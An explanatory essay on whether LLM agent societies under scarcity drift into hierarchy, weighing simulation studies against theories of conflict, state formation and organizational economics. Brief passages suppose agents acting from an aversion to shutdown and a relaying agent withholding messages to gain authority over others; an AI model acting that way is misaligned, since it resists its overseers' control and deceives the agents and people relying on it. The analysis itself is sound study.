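# Whether populations of AI agents under resource pressure drift into hierarchy

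## What the question means and how hierarchy is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on large amounts of text that produces text in response to text. An LLM agent is an LLM running in a loop, with a memory and a set of actions it can take, such as sending a message or making a trade. Researchers and companies now put many of these agents into shared environments such as simulated villages, working teams and online forums. The agents are often under resource pressure, which means they need something limited, such as food, credits or computing budget, to keep acting or to reach their goals.

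Hierarchy means a lasting ranking in which some agents direct others or have first claim on resources. Concentration is a looser term, meaning that a few agents hold a large share of wealth, attention or decisions, whether or not they command anyone. The question is whether agents that start out equal drift into hierarchy, that is, move towards it without a designer assigning ranks, and whether resource pressure causes this drift. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) defines emergent behaviour as behaviour that arises from the interaction of the parts and that nobody could deduce from the parts individually. Drift would fit this definition, so tests of one agent at a time would miss it.

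### How a simulated society runs

Much of the evidence comes from simulations, and most of these share a basic design. *Artificial Leviathan* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes one in detail. Its nine agents all run on GPT-3.5, now a very old model, and each starts with 2 units of food and 10 of land. Whenever an agent has to make a decision, the program sends the model a prompt describing the world and its rules, the agent's circumstances and traits (numbers for aggressiveness, covetousness and strength), and the last 30 events the agent took part in. The prompt also lists the actions available that day: farm, rob, trade or donate. The model replies with an action, its details and a reason. For instance, one agent offered another a unit of land for a unit of food, explaining that it wanted more food.

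The program then determines the outcome. Farming yields food equal to the agent's land multiplied by a random number between 0 and 1. If the target of a robbery resists, the program draws a winner at random, with odds that depend on the difference in strength between the two agents. It then transfers any food or land that changes hands. Each day it also deducts one unit of food from every agent. After a robbery or a trade, the model writes a short description, which the program adds to both agents' memories. A typical entry describes a failed robbery that lowered the robber's social position by one unit. Each agent's next prompt includes the entry, which may change what the agent chooses to do.

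The agents decide less than the word "society" suggests, because the designer wrote the options they choose from, set the odds and assigned a value to each outcome.

### Kinds of resource pressure

The simplest pressure is upkeep, meaning the resources an agent must regularly consume. In Dai and colleagues' world, upkeep is one unit of food a day. *Do Large Language Model Agents Exhibit a Survival Instinct?* (2025), which borrows its design from the 1990s simulation Sugarscape, uses energy instead, and its agents can share with or attack one another. The pressure from upkeep depends on how much agents can produce. In Dai and colleagues' world, a day's farming on ten units of land yields five units of food on average, so an agent that only farmed would usually build up a store, even though the paper calls this starting position a natural state of scarcity. When a simulation is described as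 scarce, it is therefore worth checking how much its agents produce and consume.

A shared stock creates another kind of pressure, because agents can destroy it by taking too much. Economists call such a stock a common-pool resource. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (Borah, 2026) simulates four agents drawing on a pool of $120. What they leave doubles before the next round, up to the original $120, but if they leave less than $12, the pool is gone for good. Together they can therefore take $60 a round forever. An agent that takes $3 more gains 1 in payoff and loses 0.75 as its quarter of what remains, while each of the other three also loses 0.75. Within a single round, taking more therefore always raises an agent's own payoff but lowers the group's total.

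Agents can also run on a fixed computing budget. In *The Energy Society* (2026), each agent has a limited supply of tokens, the word fragments a model reads and writes, and stops operating when they run out. The paper uses "survival" only as an analogy for continuing to operate. Deliberation also uses tokens, so an agent that thinks longer about how to save them has fewer left to save.

Competition for attention is the weakest case of resource pressure. On Moltbook, a forum for AI agents, accounts compete for upvotes and replies, but an account that receives none can keep posting. This competition puts an agent under pressure only if its goal requires readers or if popularity brings something it needs.

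### Holdings, attention and authority

Studies often use "hierarchy" for any of three outcomes: unequal holdings, unequal attention, and standing authority, which is one agent's lasting ability to get others to follow its instructions. Each can occur without the others. For example, suppose four agents farm and share a message board. If one has good harvests and ends up with most of the food, but the others ignore its advice and read its messages no more than anyone else's, only holdings are unequal. If all four have the same food and nearly every reply goes to the agent that happened to post first, but everyone then does what they had already planned, only attention is unequal. If food and replies are equal, but every morning one agent assigns the fields and the other three go where it sends them, that agent has standing authority, which measures of food or replies would not detect.

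The field's vocabulary hides these differences. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, find "hierarchical role separation" on Moltbook and rank accounts by "authority", but in their network method, an authority is an account that attracts comments from very active commenters, and it need not command anybody. Venkatesh and Cui (2026), in *Do Agent Societies Develop Intellectual Elites?*, count how many reasoning steps each agent contributes to a joint task and call the top contributors "elites". In a human office, the top contributors might be the managers or their subordinates.

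### The Gini coefficient and its limits

For holdings and attention the usual measure is the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when all hold the same and approaches 1 when one holds everything. It compares every agent with every other. In the form that Damgaard, in *Gini Coefficient*, gives, with n agents, holdings x and average holding μ:

G = Σᵢ Σⱼ |xᵢ − xⱼ| / (2n²μ)

If four agents hold 1, 1, 2 and 6 units, the differences between the six pairs are 0, 1, 5, 1, 5 and 4, which sum to 16. The double sum counts each pair twice, so the numerator is 32. The average holding is 2.5, so the denominator is 2 × 4² × 2.5 = 80, and G = 32/80 = 0.4.

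If one of the four agents held all ten units, G would be 0.75. In general, the maximum for n agents is (n − 1)/n, which is 0.875 for eight agents and 0.9999 for ten thousand. The Gini of a four-agent game therefore cannot be compared directly with that of a large network. Price and colleagues report a Gini of 0.992 for upvotes on Moltbook, far above the four-agent maximum. Borah's measure of equality is 1 minus the Gini, so with four agents and no negative payoffs it cannot fall below 0.25.

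The common remedy is to multiply by n/(n − 1), which turns the 0.4 of the example into 0.53. Damgaard presents this as removing small-sample bias. But Deltas (2003), in *The Small-Sample Bias of the Gini Coefficient*, concludes that the adjustment only reduces the bias, and that one can no longer tell the direction of what remains.

In a small group, one transfer can also change G a lot. If the richest of the four agents in the example gives one unit to one of the poorest, G drops from 0.4 to 0.3. Shares of the total are easier to interpret, but they depend on how many top agents are counted. Lei and Lei (2026), in *Mechanism-Implementation Divergence in a Deployed LLM Agent Economy*, studied a live 22-agent platform that the first author had built. Over six days in October 2026, the top four agents' share of activity fell from 97 to 49 percent, while the top ten still had at least 92 percent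 at the end.

Different situations can also produce the same Gini. Holdings of 0, 2, 3 and 5 also give 0.4, but one of these four agents has nothing, which matters a good deal where agents must pay upkeep. The Gini also stays the same if the richest and poorest agents swap places every day, though that would hardly count as a hierarchy.

### Who commands, and for how long

Authority is a relation between agents, so it needs its own measures. The simplest is the number of agents with no superior. Dai and colleagues' program records a link whenever one agent submits to another, and in their four baseline runs the count fell from nine, when every agent was independent, to one. Two rival blocs would give a count of two. The measure works well when the program enforces obedience, but if agents only profess loyalty, researchers have to check whether they act on it.

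Without recorded links, researchers have to infer authority from behaviour. In *Emergent Relational Order in LLM Agent Societies*, Ji, Chen and colleagues (2026) had 18 agents propose to one another how to divide their labour over 30 rounds, and scored each agent by how closely the others' final choices matched its proposals. Agents that made more proposals had more authority by this score. Agents that had accumulated higher payoffs did not, which supports treating holdings and authority as separate. This support is limited because the communities in the simulation pool their goods and redistribute them every round, so agents had little chance to turn holdings into authority. Part of the link between proposing and authority is also built into the score, since an agent that proposes nothing to others scores zero by definition. A high score may also only mean that an agent proposed what the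 others were going to do anyway.

The other measure is how long the same agents stay on top. One way to test this is to count how many leaders remain from one period to the next and compare that with chance. If five leaders out of twenty agents were drawn at random each week, one or two would repeat on average. Ji and colleagues show that authority remained unequally distributed across their 30 rounds, but that could be true even if different agents held it at different times. Li, Li and Zhou (2026), in *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?*, tested persistence separately on Moltbook and found that influence was transient, with no lasting leaders, even though upvotes there were very unequal. Many experiments are too short for such a test. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* (2026) studied sessions of 9 to 25 agents that lasted about an hour. Some agents were imitated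 more than others early on, but the authors could not tell whether the same ones would keep leading.

### Three positions, and what would count as drift

Three bodies of theory address why lasting authority might form, and they disagree about whether it requires scarcity. Theories of conflict and state formation trace it to fights over resources that the strong can seize, in which the losers submit because they have nowhere to go. If so, hierarchy should grow as resources become scarcer and easier to take, and weaken when losers can leave. Organizational economics traces it to the effort of coordination, which a leader reduces by sparing everyone from having to consult everyone else. On this account, hierarchy should grow with the size of the group and the difficulty of the task, even when resources are plentiful, and followers should gain from it. The anthropology of egalitarian groups begins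 from cases where would-be leaders fail because the other members ridicule them, refuse them, or throw them out. If groups can hold hierarchy down in this way, the same scarcity should produce it in one population and not in another, depending on whether the weaker members can act together.

A result counts as evidence of drift into hierarchy only if the agents start out equal, and equal food and land are not quite enough. Dai and colleagues' agents differ in strength from the first day. *Emergence, Asymmetry, and Value in AI Networks* acknowledges that its experiments did not control for an agent's place in the prompt sequence, which could by itself determine who leads.

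The designer must also not assign ranks. In three of Borah's four games, one agent starts as a boss or king and moves last, after seeing everything the others took. The king may take all that is left. These games test how agents use power, so they cannot show how it arises. Ji and colleagues' study is an intermediate case, because nobody appointed leaders but twelve of the eighteen agents began as members of two clans.

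Testing the effect of pressure also requires a comparison with lower pressure, keeping the same agents and rules and changing only the upkeep or the supply. Ji and colleagues never varied scarcity, yet their agents developed unequal authority, so a ranking that appears in a harsh world might well have appeared in a mild one. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) shows how much a baseline can matter in a related setting, where populations of agents chose among 48 songs. The average Gini of the songs' popularity was 0.446 when the agents chose independently and 0.794 under strong social influence, so imitation explains only part of the inequality.

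Few studies meet this standard. *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) criticizes the best-known work on agent societies for reporting cliques and converging opinions without identifying a measurable parameter that controls them or checking whether the models were simply inclined to agree. The same problem applies to authority, because a model trained to be agreeable may defer to any confident proposal, with or without scarcity. In *Toward a Science of AI Agent Societies*, Lee, Bu and colleagues (2026) want researchers to treat the conditions of a society as variables they can adjust and compare. Outside researchers cannot do that on a public platform, and Lee and colleagues add that Moltbook's public traces do not reveal how much the agents decide for themselves rather than being prompted by their users. Such data can establish concentration, but evidence of drift has to come mostly from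 controlled simulations, which include parts that their designers wrote.

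## The case that conflict over scarce resources produces hierarchy

Theories of conflict tie authority to resource pressure more closely than the other two positions do, but they give different reasons why obeying is the best option left to the losers. Some of these reasons could apply to AI agents, and others may not.

### Hobbes's argument for a sovereign

In *Leviathan* (1651), the English philosopher Thomas Hobbes argues that people are roughly equal in ability. Some are stronger or quicker than others, but even the weakest can kill the strongest by a trick or by joining with others. Hobbes reasons that this equality gives people equal hope of getting what they want, so if two people want something they cannot both have, neither has a reason to give way, and they become enemies.

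Hobbes's next premise is distrust. Someone who plants a field has to expect others to come in force and take it, and whoever takes it faces the same danger from the next group. The most reasonable protection is to strike first and keep mastering others until nobody left is strong enough to be a threat. Even people who would be content with little have to do this, because some people enjoy conquest and would soon overpower anyone who only defended themselves. Hobbes adds a third cause of quarrel, glory, which makes people fight over slights. The result is a war of everyone against everyone, by which he means a standing readiness to fight rather than constant battle. Nobody farms or builds much, since nobody can count on keeping the results.

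Scarcity plays a smaller part in conflict than one might expect. Two people who want the same thing and cannot share it have enough reason to quarrel, and people can quarrel over reputation even when food is plentiful.

To end the war, people would have to give up their right to take whatever they can. Each has reason to do so only if the others do too, since anyone who goes first is left open to attack. Promises do not help because, as Hobbes writes in the chapter *Of the Causes, Generation, and Definition of a Commonwealth*, "covenants, without the sword, are but words". He then rejects lesser remedies. A small alliance fails because an enemy needs only a few extra fighters to beat it, which invites attack. A large crowd fails if its members all follow their own judgement, since they get in one another's way. A commander appointed for a single war fails because the allies fall out once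 the enemy has gone. Hobbes concludes that people need a permanent power, held by one person or an assembly, to which everyone hands over the right to govern themselves. People can set it up by agreement, or a conqueror can impose it by sparing the defeated in return for obedience.

The first route has a gap. If promises are only words until someone can enforce them, so is the promise to obey a sovereign who can't yet enforce anything. Conquest avoids this problem because the victor is already armed, and most later theories rely on it.

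Hobbes also explains why bees and ants manage without a sovereign. They do not compete for honour, none thinks it could run things better than the rest, and what is good for each is good for all. By that reasoning, AI agents that all pursue one shared goal would not need a sovereign to keep the peace, so his argument for one applies to agents whose goals conflict.

### Losers who cannot leave

In 1970, the anthropologist Robert Carneiro proposed a theory of the state that explains why the losers of a conflict stay within reach of the winners, a question Hobbes does not ask. The theory's central condition is circumscription, meaning that the losers have nowhere worth moving to. According to the National Academy of Sciences' memoir of Carneiro (2024), he argued that the more tightly natural or social barriers limit an overpopulated village's options, the more likely war is to intensify and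 the winners are to annex the losers.

*Circumscription Theory of the Origins of the State* (Zinkina, Korotayev and Andreev, 2016) describes how land shortage can lead to the formation of states. Population grows until land runs short. In the Amazon basin, part of a village could then move onto unoccupied land, so people spread out and no states formed. Where desert, mountains, water or neighbouring societies block the way to new land, villages fight over the land they have. The winners subordinate the losers, villages combine into chiefdoms, and some chiefdoms conquer others and become states.

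Zinkina and colleagues doubt this theory. They argue that it works only if villages wanted to rule their neighbours, and that most did not. To test this, they sorted 166 societies by the number of administrative levels above the local community and recorded what each one fought for.

| Levels above the community | Societies | Fought to subjugate territory or people | Fought for land | Fought for plunder |
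|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 72 | 1% | 18% | 58% |
| 1 | 43 | 12% | 44% | 72% |
| 2 | 22 | 41% | 36% | 86% |
| 3 | 18 | 61% | 39% | 44% |
| 4 | 11 | 82% | 27% | 27% |

They conclude that wars of conquest are more a result of chiefdoms and states than a cause of them. But the table isn't enough to establish this. A village that conquers its neighbour gains an administrative level and moves down a row, so independent villages that practise conquest would be rare even if conquest had created every chiefdom.

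The New Guinea Highlands are a stronger counterexample. People have farmed there for five or six thousand years, living densely and hemmed in by terrain and neighbours, yet no chiefdoms seem to have appeared before the modern state of Papua New Guinea in 1975. This fits the subtitle of Gibson's *Carneiro's Social Circumscription Theory* (2012), "necessary but not sufficient".

Carneiro later proposed a different path to the first chiefdoms. Villages ally for defence and appoint a war leader, whose powers at first lapse when the fighting stops. With each new war the leader keeps a little more power afterwards, and eventually one refuses to step down. In Hobbes's account, by contrast, the commander's power remains temporary. Zinkina and colleagues find Carneiro's later version plausible but point out that it works just as well without circumscription. It also suggests checking whether an AI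 agent that others put in charge during an emergency is still in charge afterwards.

### Rulers who live off what they can take

In *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* (1993), the economist Mancur Olson explains when a victor gains more by governing the losers than by robbing them. Under anarchy, roving bandits steal whatever they find, so people stop producing and there is soon little left to steal. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out can take a regular share instead. This stationary bandit gains when the subjects produce more, which gives him a reason to provide order and other public goods. Both he and his subjects can end up better off than under roving bandits.

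The argument depends on how long the bandit expects to stay. According to Olson, a ruler who expects a short tenure does best by seizing any asset worth more than the tax it would yield in that time. Suppose a herd is worth 100 and yields 10 a year in tax. A ruler who expects to last five years gets 50 by taxing the herd and 100 by seizing it. Taxing brings in more only if the ruler expects to last more than ten years.

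In *Monopoly of Taxation Without a Monopoly of Violence*, Henn, Mastaki Mugaruka and colleagues found that when a military operation in the Democratic Republic of the Congo made it impossible for rebels to tax villages, the rebels plundered the same people they had been taxing. A villager quoted in the paper explained that armed groups without long-term control of a village prefer to pillage, since "there is nothing for them to save".

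The stationary bandit also needs something to tax. The usual account of early states is that farming produced a surplus that fed an elite. Mayshar, Moav and Pascali (2021), in *The Origin of the State*, argue that what counted was appropriability, meaning how easily someone else can see, store and take a resource. Cereals keep well once harvested, so a tax collector who arrives after the harvest finds much of the year's food in one place and can store what he takes. Root crops store less well and are harder to tax. *The Origin of the State* finds in its data that growing cereals caused hierarchy to develop, while more productive land had no similar effect. It also reports that societies living on roots or tubers had about as much hierarchy as societies that did not farm at all. In a statement from the University of Warwick (2022), Mayshar calls highly productive roots and tubers "a curse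 of plenty" because they prevented states from emerging.

Carneiro argues that villages fight because land is short, whereas Mayshar and colleagues argue that elites arise because there is something worth taking and no good way to hide it. If Mayshar and colleagues are right, scarcity alone need not produce hierarchy, because a population could be very short of food and still have nothing that a ruler could live off.

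### Coltan and gold in eastern Congo

Sánchez de la Sierra (2018), in *On the Origins of the State*, tested the appropriability argument in present-day eastern Congo, where the two main minerals differ greatly in how easy they are to hide. A miner digs about 20 kilograms of coltan a day, which porters carry out in sacks of up to 75 kilograms. A day's gold weighs ten grams at most, and miners routinely conceal it. Some of the many armed groups in the area run something close to a government. One had 2,377 fighters and administrators, taxed 38,480 adults in 108 villages, and had its own census and anthem.

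The study used two price shocks that came from outside the region. In 2000, demand for a part of Sony's PlayStation 2 pushed coltan from $90 to $590 a kilogram before the price collapsed at the end of the year. The price of gold rose after 2006, reaching up to six times its earlier level by 2012. Surveyors reconstructed the yearly history of 239 villages and 411 mines from 1995 onwards through interviews and week-long sessions with knowledgeable local people. Sánchez de la Sierra then compared how places with coltan, gold or neither changed as world prices moved.

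Fighting came first. The share of coltan municipalities that were attacked rose by 65 percentage points in 2000, compared with 25 points in gold municipalities. Armed groups then settled at the coltan mines, where they taxed the sacks leaving the mines and provided protection. An index of these activities rose by 0.16 standard deviations for each doubling of the coltan price, and the effect was concentrated in mines near the airstrips that traders used to fly the coltan out.

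When the gold price rose, the armed groups settled in the villages where miners' families lived and spent their earnings. They sold work permits, taxed food markets and built an administration to collect the money. The corresponding index for the villages rose by 0.33 standard deviations for each doubling of the gold price. Because miners hid their gold, the groups moved to where the money was spent and built a more elaborate government there than coltan had required.

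Taxation and protection at the coltan mines took three to six years to fall back to the level of other areas, although the world price had collapsed within a year. Traders kept stockpiling because they expected the price to recover, but Sánchez de la Sierra found that the local price could not explain why armed groups stayed so long.

Household welfare also rose under some of these rulers. An index of savings, weddings and immigration was 0.24 standard deviations higher under militias and 0.32 higher under Congolese army units, but no higher under groups tied to foreign interests. Organizational economics predicts that followers gain from having a leader, but these households sometimes gained from rulers who had come to tax them. So evidence that followers benefit does not by itself show that a hierarchy formed to coordinate them.

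The data come from people's memories of events up to two decades earlier, and the estimates keep the expected sign in about 70 percent of the possible ranges of years. The larger limit for the question of drift is that the armed groups already had weapons and commanders before either price changed. The study shows where rulers settle and what they tax, but it does not show equals becoming unequal. The groups were also responding to a boom rather than a shortage.

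### War and farming in the historical record

In *Disentangling the evolutionary drivers of social complexity*, Turchin, Whitehouse and colleagues (2022) tested rival theories in a single statistical analysis. Their database covers 373 societies in 35 regions, from 9600 BCE to 1900 CE. They measured complexity by a society's size, the specialization of its government, and the number of levels in its military, administrative and settlement hierarchies. They asked which of 17 conditions in one century predicted complexity in the next, after allowing for how complex the society already was. The time lag is meant to separate causes of complexity from things that merely grow alongside it.

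After they had tried more than 100,000 combinations, two kinds of condition remained. One was agriculture, measured by its productivity and by how long a region had practised it. The other was war between societies, measured by the variety and sophistication of weapons and armour and by the spread of iron and cavalry. Iron and cavalry had the strongest effect on all three measures. Very large empires arose in the main regions of Eurasia three or four centuries after cavalry did. Farming by itself was not enough, since 23 percent of the regions where it was common by 500 BCE had no large state before 1500 CE.

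Theories in which states grow because they provide a service did badly when Turchin and colleagues compared models using a score that rewards fit and penalizes extra variables. A model that trails the leading one by more than 10 points has essentially no support. The best models combining agriculture with services such as irrigation or markets trailed it by 23 to 63 points.

These results only partly support the conflict position, because theories of conflict within societies failed as well. Class divisions and a society's existing levels of command did not help predict growth. Growing cereals instead of root crops did not help either, which counts against Mayshar and colleagues. The two studies also disagree about productivity, which Turchin and colleagues found to matter. Part of the disagreement may arise because the studies address different questions. Mayshar and colleagues want to know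 why hierarchy appears at all, while a century-by-century test mostly tracks societies that already have some. Such a test could easily miss a condition that matters only when hierarchy first appears.

The study supports the claim that competition between groups builds hierarchy inside them. It does not test Hobbes's idea of a war among individuals. For AI agents, the closer parallel is rival teams, each of which may need a chain of command to beat the others. There is also little independent confirmation. *Cliodynamics in indexed scientific literature (2003–2026)*, a review of research that applies mathematics to history, counts eight quantitative studies of social complexity, six of which use the same database.

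### How winning turns into rank

Neither the Congo study nor the historical database explains how a ranking starts among equals. Bonabeau, Theraulaz and Deneubourg (1995), in *Phase diagram of a model of self-organizing hierarchies*, offer a mechanism, which they devised for animal societies. Every individual has a strength F, and all begin with the same value. When individuals i and j fight, i wins with probability

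P = 1 / (1 + exp(−η(Fᵢ − Fⱼ)))

After a fight, the winner's strength goes up and the loser's goes down, and both gradually return towards the starting value. The parameter η sets how much strength affects who wins. At η = 0 either side is equally likely to win, and at high values the stronger side wins even if its lead is slight.

If η = 0.5 and each fight adds 1 to the winner's score and subtracts 1 from the loser's, two opponents with no previous fights have even odds. After one fight, the winner leads by 2 (+1 to −1) and has a 1/(1 + e⁻¹), or 73 percent, chance of winning a rematch. A second win extends the lead to 4 and raises the chance to 88 percent. The winner of the first fight therefore has a 64 percent chance of also winning the next two, compared with 25 percent if earlier fights had no effect on later ones.

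Forgetting has the opposite effect. Suppose one of the two has a small lead d. The next fight moves the lead up or down by 2. The average change is 2(2P − 1), or roughly ηd when the lead is small, so with η = 0.5 a fight multiplies a small lead by about 1.5 on average. The lead then fades until the two meet again. If it shrinks by more than a third in that time, the pair drifts back towards even odds, however many times they fight. If it shrinks by less than a third, the lead tends to grow until the stronger one is nearly certain to win and only forgetting limits the lead.

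In the full model, individuals move and fight when they meet, so crowding makes fights more frequent. The population stays equal up to a certain density, above which ranks form gradually or suddenly, depending on η. *Phase transition in hierarchy model of Bonabeau et al* (2002) reports a sharp jump in a variant where inequality affects who wins. Stauffer (2005), in *Sociophysics Simulations IV*, stresses that the ranks are random, since the individuals at the top are just those that won early.

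This adds to Carneiro's argument. Closed borders keep the losers in place, and they also make the same parties meet again before they have forgotten the last fight. Scarcity could have a similar effect by giving them more to fight over. But the model's individuals cannot refuse a fight, leave, or gang up on a winner, and Hobbes thought ganging up was what kept the strong from being safe. The model also produces only a ranking of who beats whom, in which nobody follows instructions, though the winners may get first claim on food.

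### When scarcity scatters or kills

The main objection is that a shortage often doesn't end in submission. Amazonian villages split and moved. Zinkina and colleagues describe farming communities whose wars ended with the victors killing the men, capturing the women and resettling the land, which left few subjects to rule. Hunter-gatherers mostly raided for plunder and captives and then went home. Existing hierarchies can also break down. *The cultural evolution and ecology of institutions* finds that societies sometimes shrink and lose complexity, although gains seem to be more common than losses.

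All of these cases are compatible with the conflict position, which never predicted that scarcity alone would produce hierarchy. The losers submit only if they cannot leave and are worth more to the winner alive. Olson's reasoning shows when the second condition holds. In Dai and colleagues' world, an agent with the starting ten units of land produces on average four more units of food a day than it eats, and a stronger agent could take most of that surplus indefinitely. An agent with two units of land produces only what it eats. Taxing it would starve it, so the stronger agent does better to take the land.

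If this is right, hierarchy should be most likely at a middle level of scarcity, where there is enough pressure to cause fights and enough surplus to support a ruler. Researchers who compared only a rich world with a starving one could find no hierarchy in either and wrongly conclude that scarcity does not matter. However, defenders of the theory could explain away any failed prediction by adding enough conditions, and they already have to explain New Guinea. To test the theory fairly, researchers have to decide before the experiment whether losers can leave and how much a subordinate agent produces beyond its upkeep.

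### Which premises hold for AI agents

Whether AI agents can leave depends on how the designer builds their environment, whereas Carneiro's villages were confined by geography. In Dai and colleagues' world, no available action takes an agent out of a robber's reach, but an account on an open platform can easily stop replying or move elsewhere. Agents also differ in whether they have a reason to submit. Hobbes's people submit because they are afraid to die, but running out of energy gives an agent a reason to submit only if it has a goal that requires it to keep running, or has picked up an aversion to shutting down from the human writing it was trained on.

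Resources differ just as much in how easily an agent can seize them. Food and land in a simulation are easy to take if the rules include robbery. If the program assigns each agent a computing budget, other agents can't take it unless the rules allow transfers or they get hold of the agent's password. Upvotes can't be stolen, though an agent could demand them. The gold miners are a reason not to rely too much on these differences. An agent that can't take another's budget may still be able to control what the budget buys, for example by guarding the only tool or data source that the others need.

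The premise about memory is the least certain. Losing a fight does not change the model an agent runs on, so a defeat affects its later choices only if a record of it appears in the prompt. In Bonabeau and colleagues' model, strength fades with time, so frequent fights can change it faster than it fades. But Dai and colleagues' agents see only their last 30 events, so the more often they fight, the sooner each fight drops off the list. Crowding such agents together might therefore not produce ranks in the way Bonabeau and colleagues' model predicts.

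However, differences in what agents own can preserve the effects of a conflict they no longer remember. A robbed agent still has less land after the robbery has dropped out of its prompt, and the robber still has more. An experiment to test whether remembered defeats create ranks would have to vary how much the agents remember without changing what they own.

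## The case that hierarchy forms because it saves effort

In organizational economics, hierarchy can form because work takes less effort under direction, even without scarcity or fighting. The theory has to explain both why information should pass through a few members of a group and why anyone would agree to take orders from them. Most of its well-known calculations address only the flow of information.

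### Why firms give orders

Prices can coordinate a great deal of work between people who never meet, so Coase (1937), in *The Nature of the Firm*, asks why firms exist. Inside a firm, a worker moves from one department to another because a manager says so, even though no price has changed. Coase argues that using prices has costs, because people have to find out what the prices are and negotiate a separate contract for each exchange. A firm replaces many of these contracts with one, in which the worker accepts a wage and agrees to follow the employer's directions within certain limits.

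This contract is most useful when the employer can't yet tell what work will come up. A shop owner may know that she needs help for a year without knowing which days she'll need someone to stock shelves and which days to make deliveries. By paying once for the right to assign each day's work, she can avoid bargaining with someone every morning.

Coase doubts that firms exist largely because people enjoy leading or being led. Most people seem to value being their own master, and if bosses wanted power for its own sake they would pay for it, but they usually earn money by directing others. Coase also rejects the idea that specialization by itself requires a boss, since prices already coordinate specialists. Anyone who argues that the division of labour leads to hierarchy therefore has to show that giving orders is cheaper than the alternatives.

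The worker in this theory submits to authority, but only within limits and in return for pay. However, the theory starts with an employer who can already afford to pay others. It explains why authority is worth having, but not which of several equals would end up with it.

### Fewer links and faster sums

If a hundred agents all talk to each other, they need 100 × 99 / 2 = 4,950 links. In a tree, every agent except the one at the top needs only a link to the agent above it, for a total of 99. For example, the top agent could have nine agents below it, each with ten more below. No agent then deals with more than eleven others, and a message between any two takes at most four steps. With two hundred agents, linking every pair takes 19,900 links, while a tree takes 199.

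A tree can also save time. Radner (1993), in *The Organization of Decentralized Information Processing*, treats managers as information processors of limited capacity. He measures an organization's efficiency by how many processors it uses and how long it takes to turn incoming information into a decision. The basic example in this line of work, as in *Efficient Parallel Addition*, is adding numbers. Suppose a company needs the total sales of eight shops. One processor that adds two numbers at a time needs seven steps. Two processors need four steps, and doubling the number of processors again, to four, saves only one more step. The four processors reduce the eight numbers to four, then to two, then to the total.

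The four processors still perform seven additions in total, and they also send three messages that a single processor would not need. A tree therefore gets the answer sooner but takes slightly more work. *Real-Time Decentralized Information Processing and Returns to Scale* describes the same benefit in organizations, which can finish a task faster or handle a faster flow of tasks by hiring more administrators.

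### A tree of messages has no boss

Neither calculation gives anyone the right to command or to take more. The processor that ends up with the total is the one that kept adding after the others had stopped, and any of the four could have done it. Similarly, twenty friends can arrange a dinner more easily if one of them collects everyone's free dates than if all twenty write to each other, but the others don't owe the organizer obedience or a larger portion.

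The organizer does get an opportunity to withhold information. Someone who collects the dates can leave out an inconvenient one, and an agent that relays messages between two teams can hold some of them back. This turns into authority only if the others cannot check the information or bypass the organizer.

Agents can save links without a central agent. A hundred agents that all read and write one shared task list have a hundred links, one more than in the tree, and no agent has to direct the others.

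### Passing hard problems upward

In *Hierarchies and the Organization of Knowledge in Production* (2000), the economist Luis Garicano argues that organizations have ranks that differ in knowledge because this saves on training. Most problems at work are routine, and a few are rare and difficult. If every worker were trained to solve the rare ones, each would seldom use the training, so it is cheaper for workers to learn the routine problems and pass the rest to a specialist. If ten workers each meet ten hard problems a month, one specialist can spend the month on all hundred, and the firm pays for the training once instead of ten times. The hardest problems can go up another level, where even fewer people are needed, so the organization takes the shape of a pyramid.

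But a specialist can answer questions without giving orders. Coase had made this point against the economist Frank Knight, who argued that uncertainty puts people with confidence and good judgement in charge of others. Coase replied that people with better knowledge can also sell it as advice, and that every business buys advice from outsiders without taking orders from them.

### What hierarchy costs

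Coase explains why a single firm doesn't run the whole economy, even if direction saves so much effort. As a firm grows, each additional transaction becomes harder to manage, and managers make more mistakes about where people and materials would be most useful, especially when the work is varied or spread out, or when conditions change often. A firm stops growing when managing one more transaction would cost as much as leaving it to the market or to another firm.

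In *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size* (1967), the economist Oliver Williamson traces the limit on a firm's size to a loss of control between layers. Subordinates carry out only part of what their superiors intend, and the losses compound with each layer. If 90 percent of the intent survives each step down, 81 percent survives two steps and 66 percent survives four. Growth can still be profitable for a while. If every manager has five subordinates, another layer means five times as many workers at the bottom and 4.5 times as much useful work. But the wage bill also grows about fivefold, so each unit of output costs more with every added layer, until the firm can no longer cover the cost.

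Each layer also adds delay. Conditions may change while a report goes up four levels and an order comes back down, which is a reason to leave urgent decisions to the people who see the problem first. Organizational economics therefore predicts hierarchies of limited depth, whose members make some decisions themselves.

### What copies of one model have to gain

Garicano's argument applies less well to AI agents than the others do. Copies of the same model start with the same knowledge, so an agent that passes a hard problem to another copy gains little more than a second attempt. Passing problems up makes more sense if a team mixes a cheap model with a stronger, more expensive one. Asking another agent can also help somewhat if the agents have read different files, but then the best agent to ask depends on the topic, so there is no reason to put any single agent at the top.

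Radner's premise of limited capacity holds for AI agents, since a model can take in only a limited amount of text at once. Suppose each of a hundred agents writes a 500-token report every round. If every agent reads all the others' reports, they read a total of 4.95 million tokens per round. If one report goes up each link of the tree and one instruction of the same length comes down, the total is 99,000. But the agent at the top then works from summaries of summaries, and each summary may leave out something important, much as in Williamson's argument.

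The kind of resource pressure therefore matters. A deadline favours a tree of agents working in parallel, while a tight token budget favours less communication. If the whole job fits into one agent's context, letting that agent do it alone may use the fewest tokens.

Duplicated work also remains a problem, and it may be worse among copies of one model than among people, because copies in the same situation are likely to pick the same task. A coordinator could prevent this by assigning tasks, or agents could claim them on a shared list. Experiments on self-organizing teams can show which method the teams choose.

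It is uncertain what Coase's argument implies for agents. Bargaining over every exchange uses tokens, which favors a standing arrangement in which one agent directs another. But Coase observes that an invention such as the telephone can make firms larger or smaller, depending on whether it lowers the cost of management or the cost of using markets more. Language models lower both. If all the agents work for one owner, they also need no contracts with one another, because the owner can instruct each of them. A chain of command in such a team would often be the owner's design rather than drift.

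### How large a group can get without a leader

The anthropology paper *Organizational Structure and Scalar Stress* (Johnson, 1982) also counts links. It uses the number of pairs in a group to measure scalar stress, the strain that grows as more members have to deal with one another. Johnson reviews experiments in which small groups solved problems together. Leaders emerged most often in groups of about six. Larger groups without a leader agreed less and were less satisfied with their performance, while groups of fewer than six sometimes did better without one. Johnson suspects that the threshold reflects the limits of human judgement and short-term memory, so there is no reason to expect the same number for AI agents.

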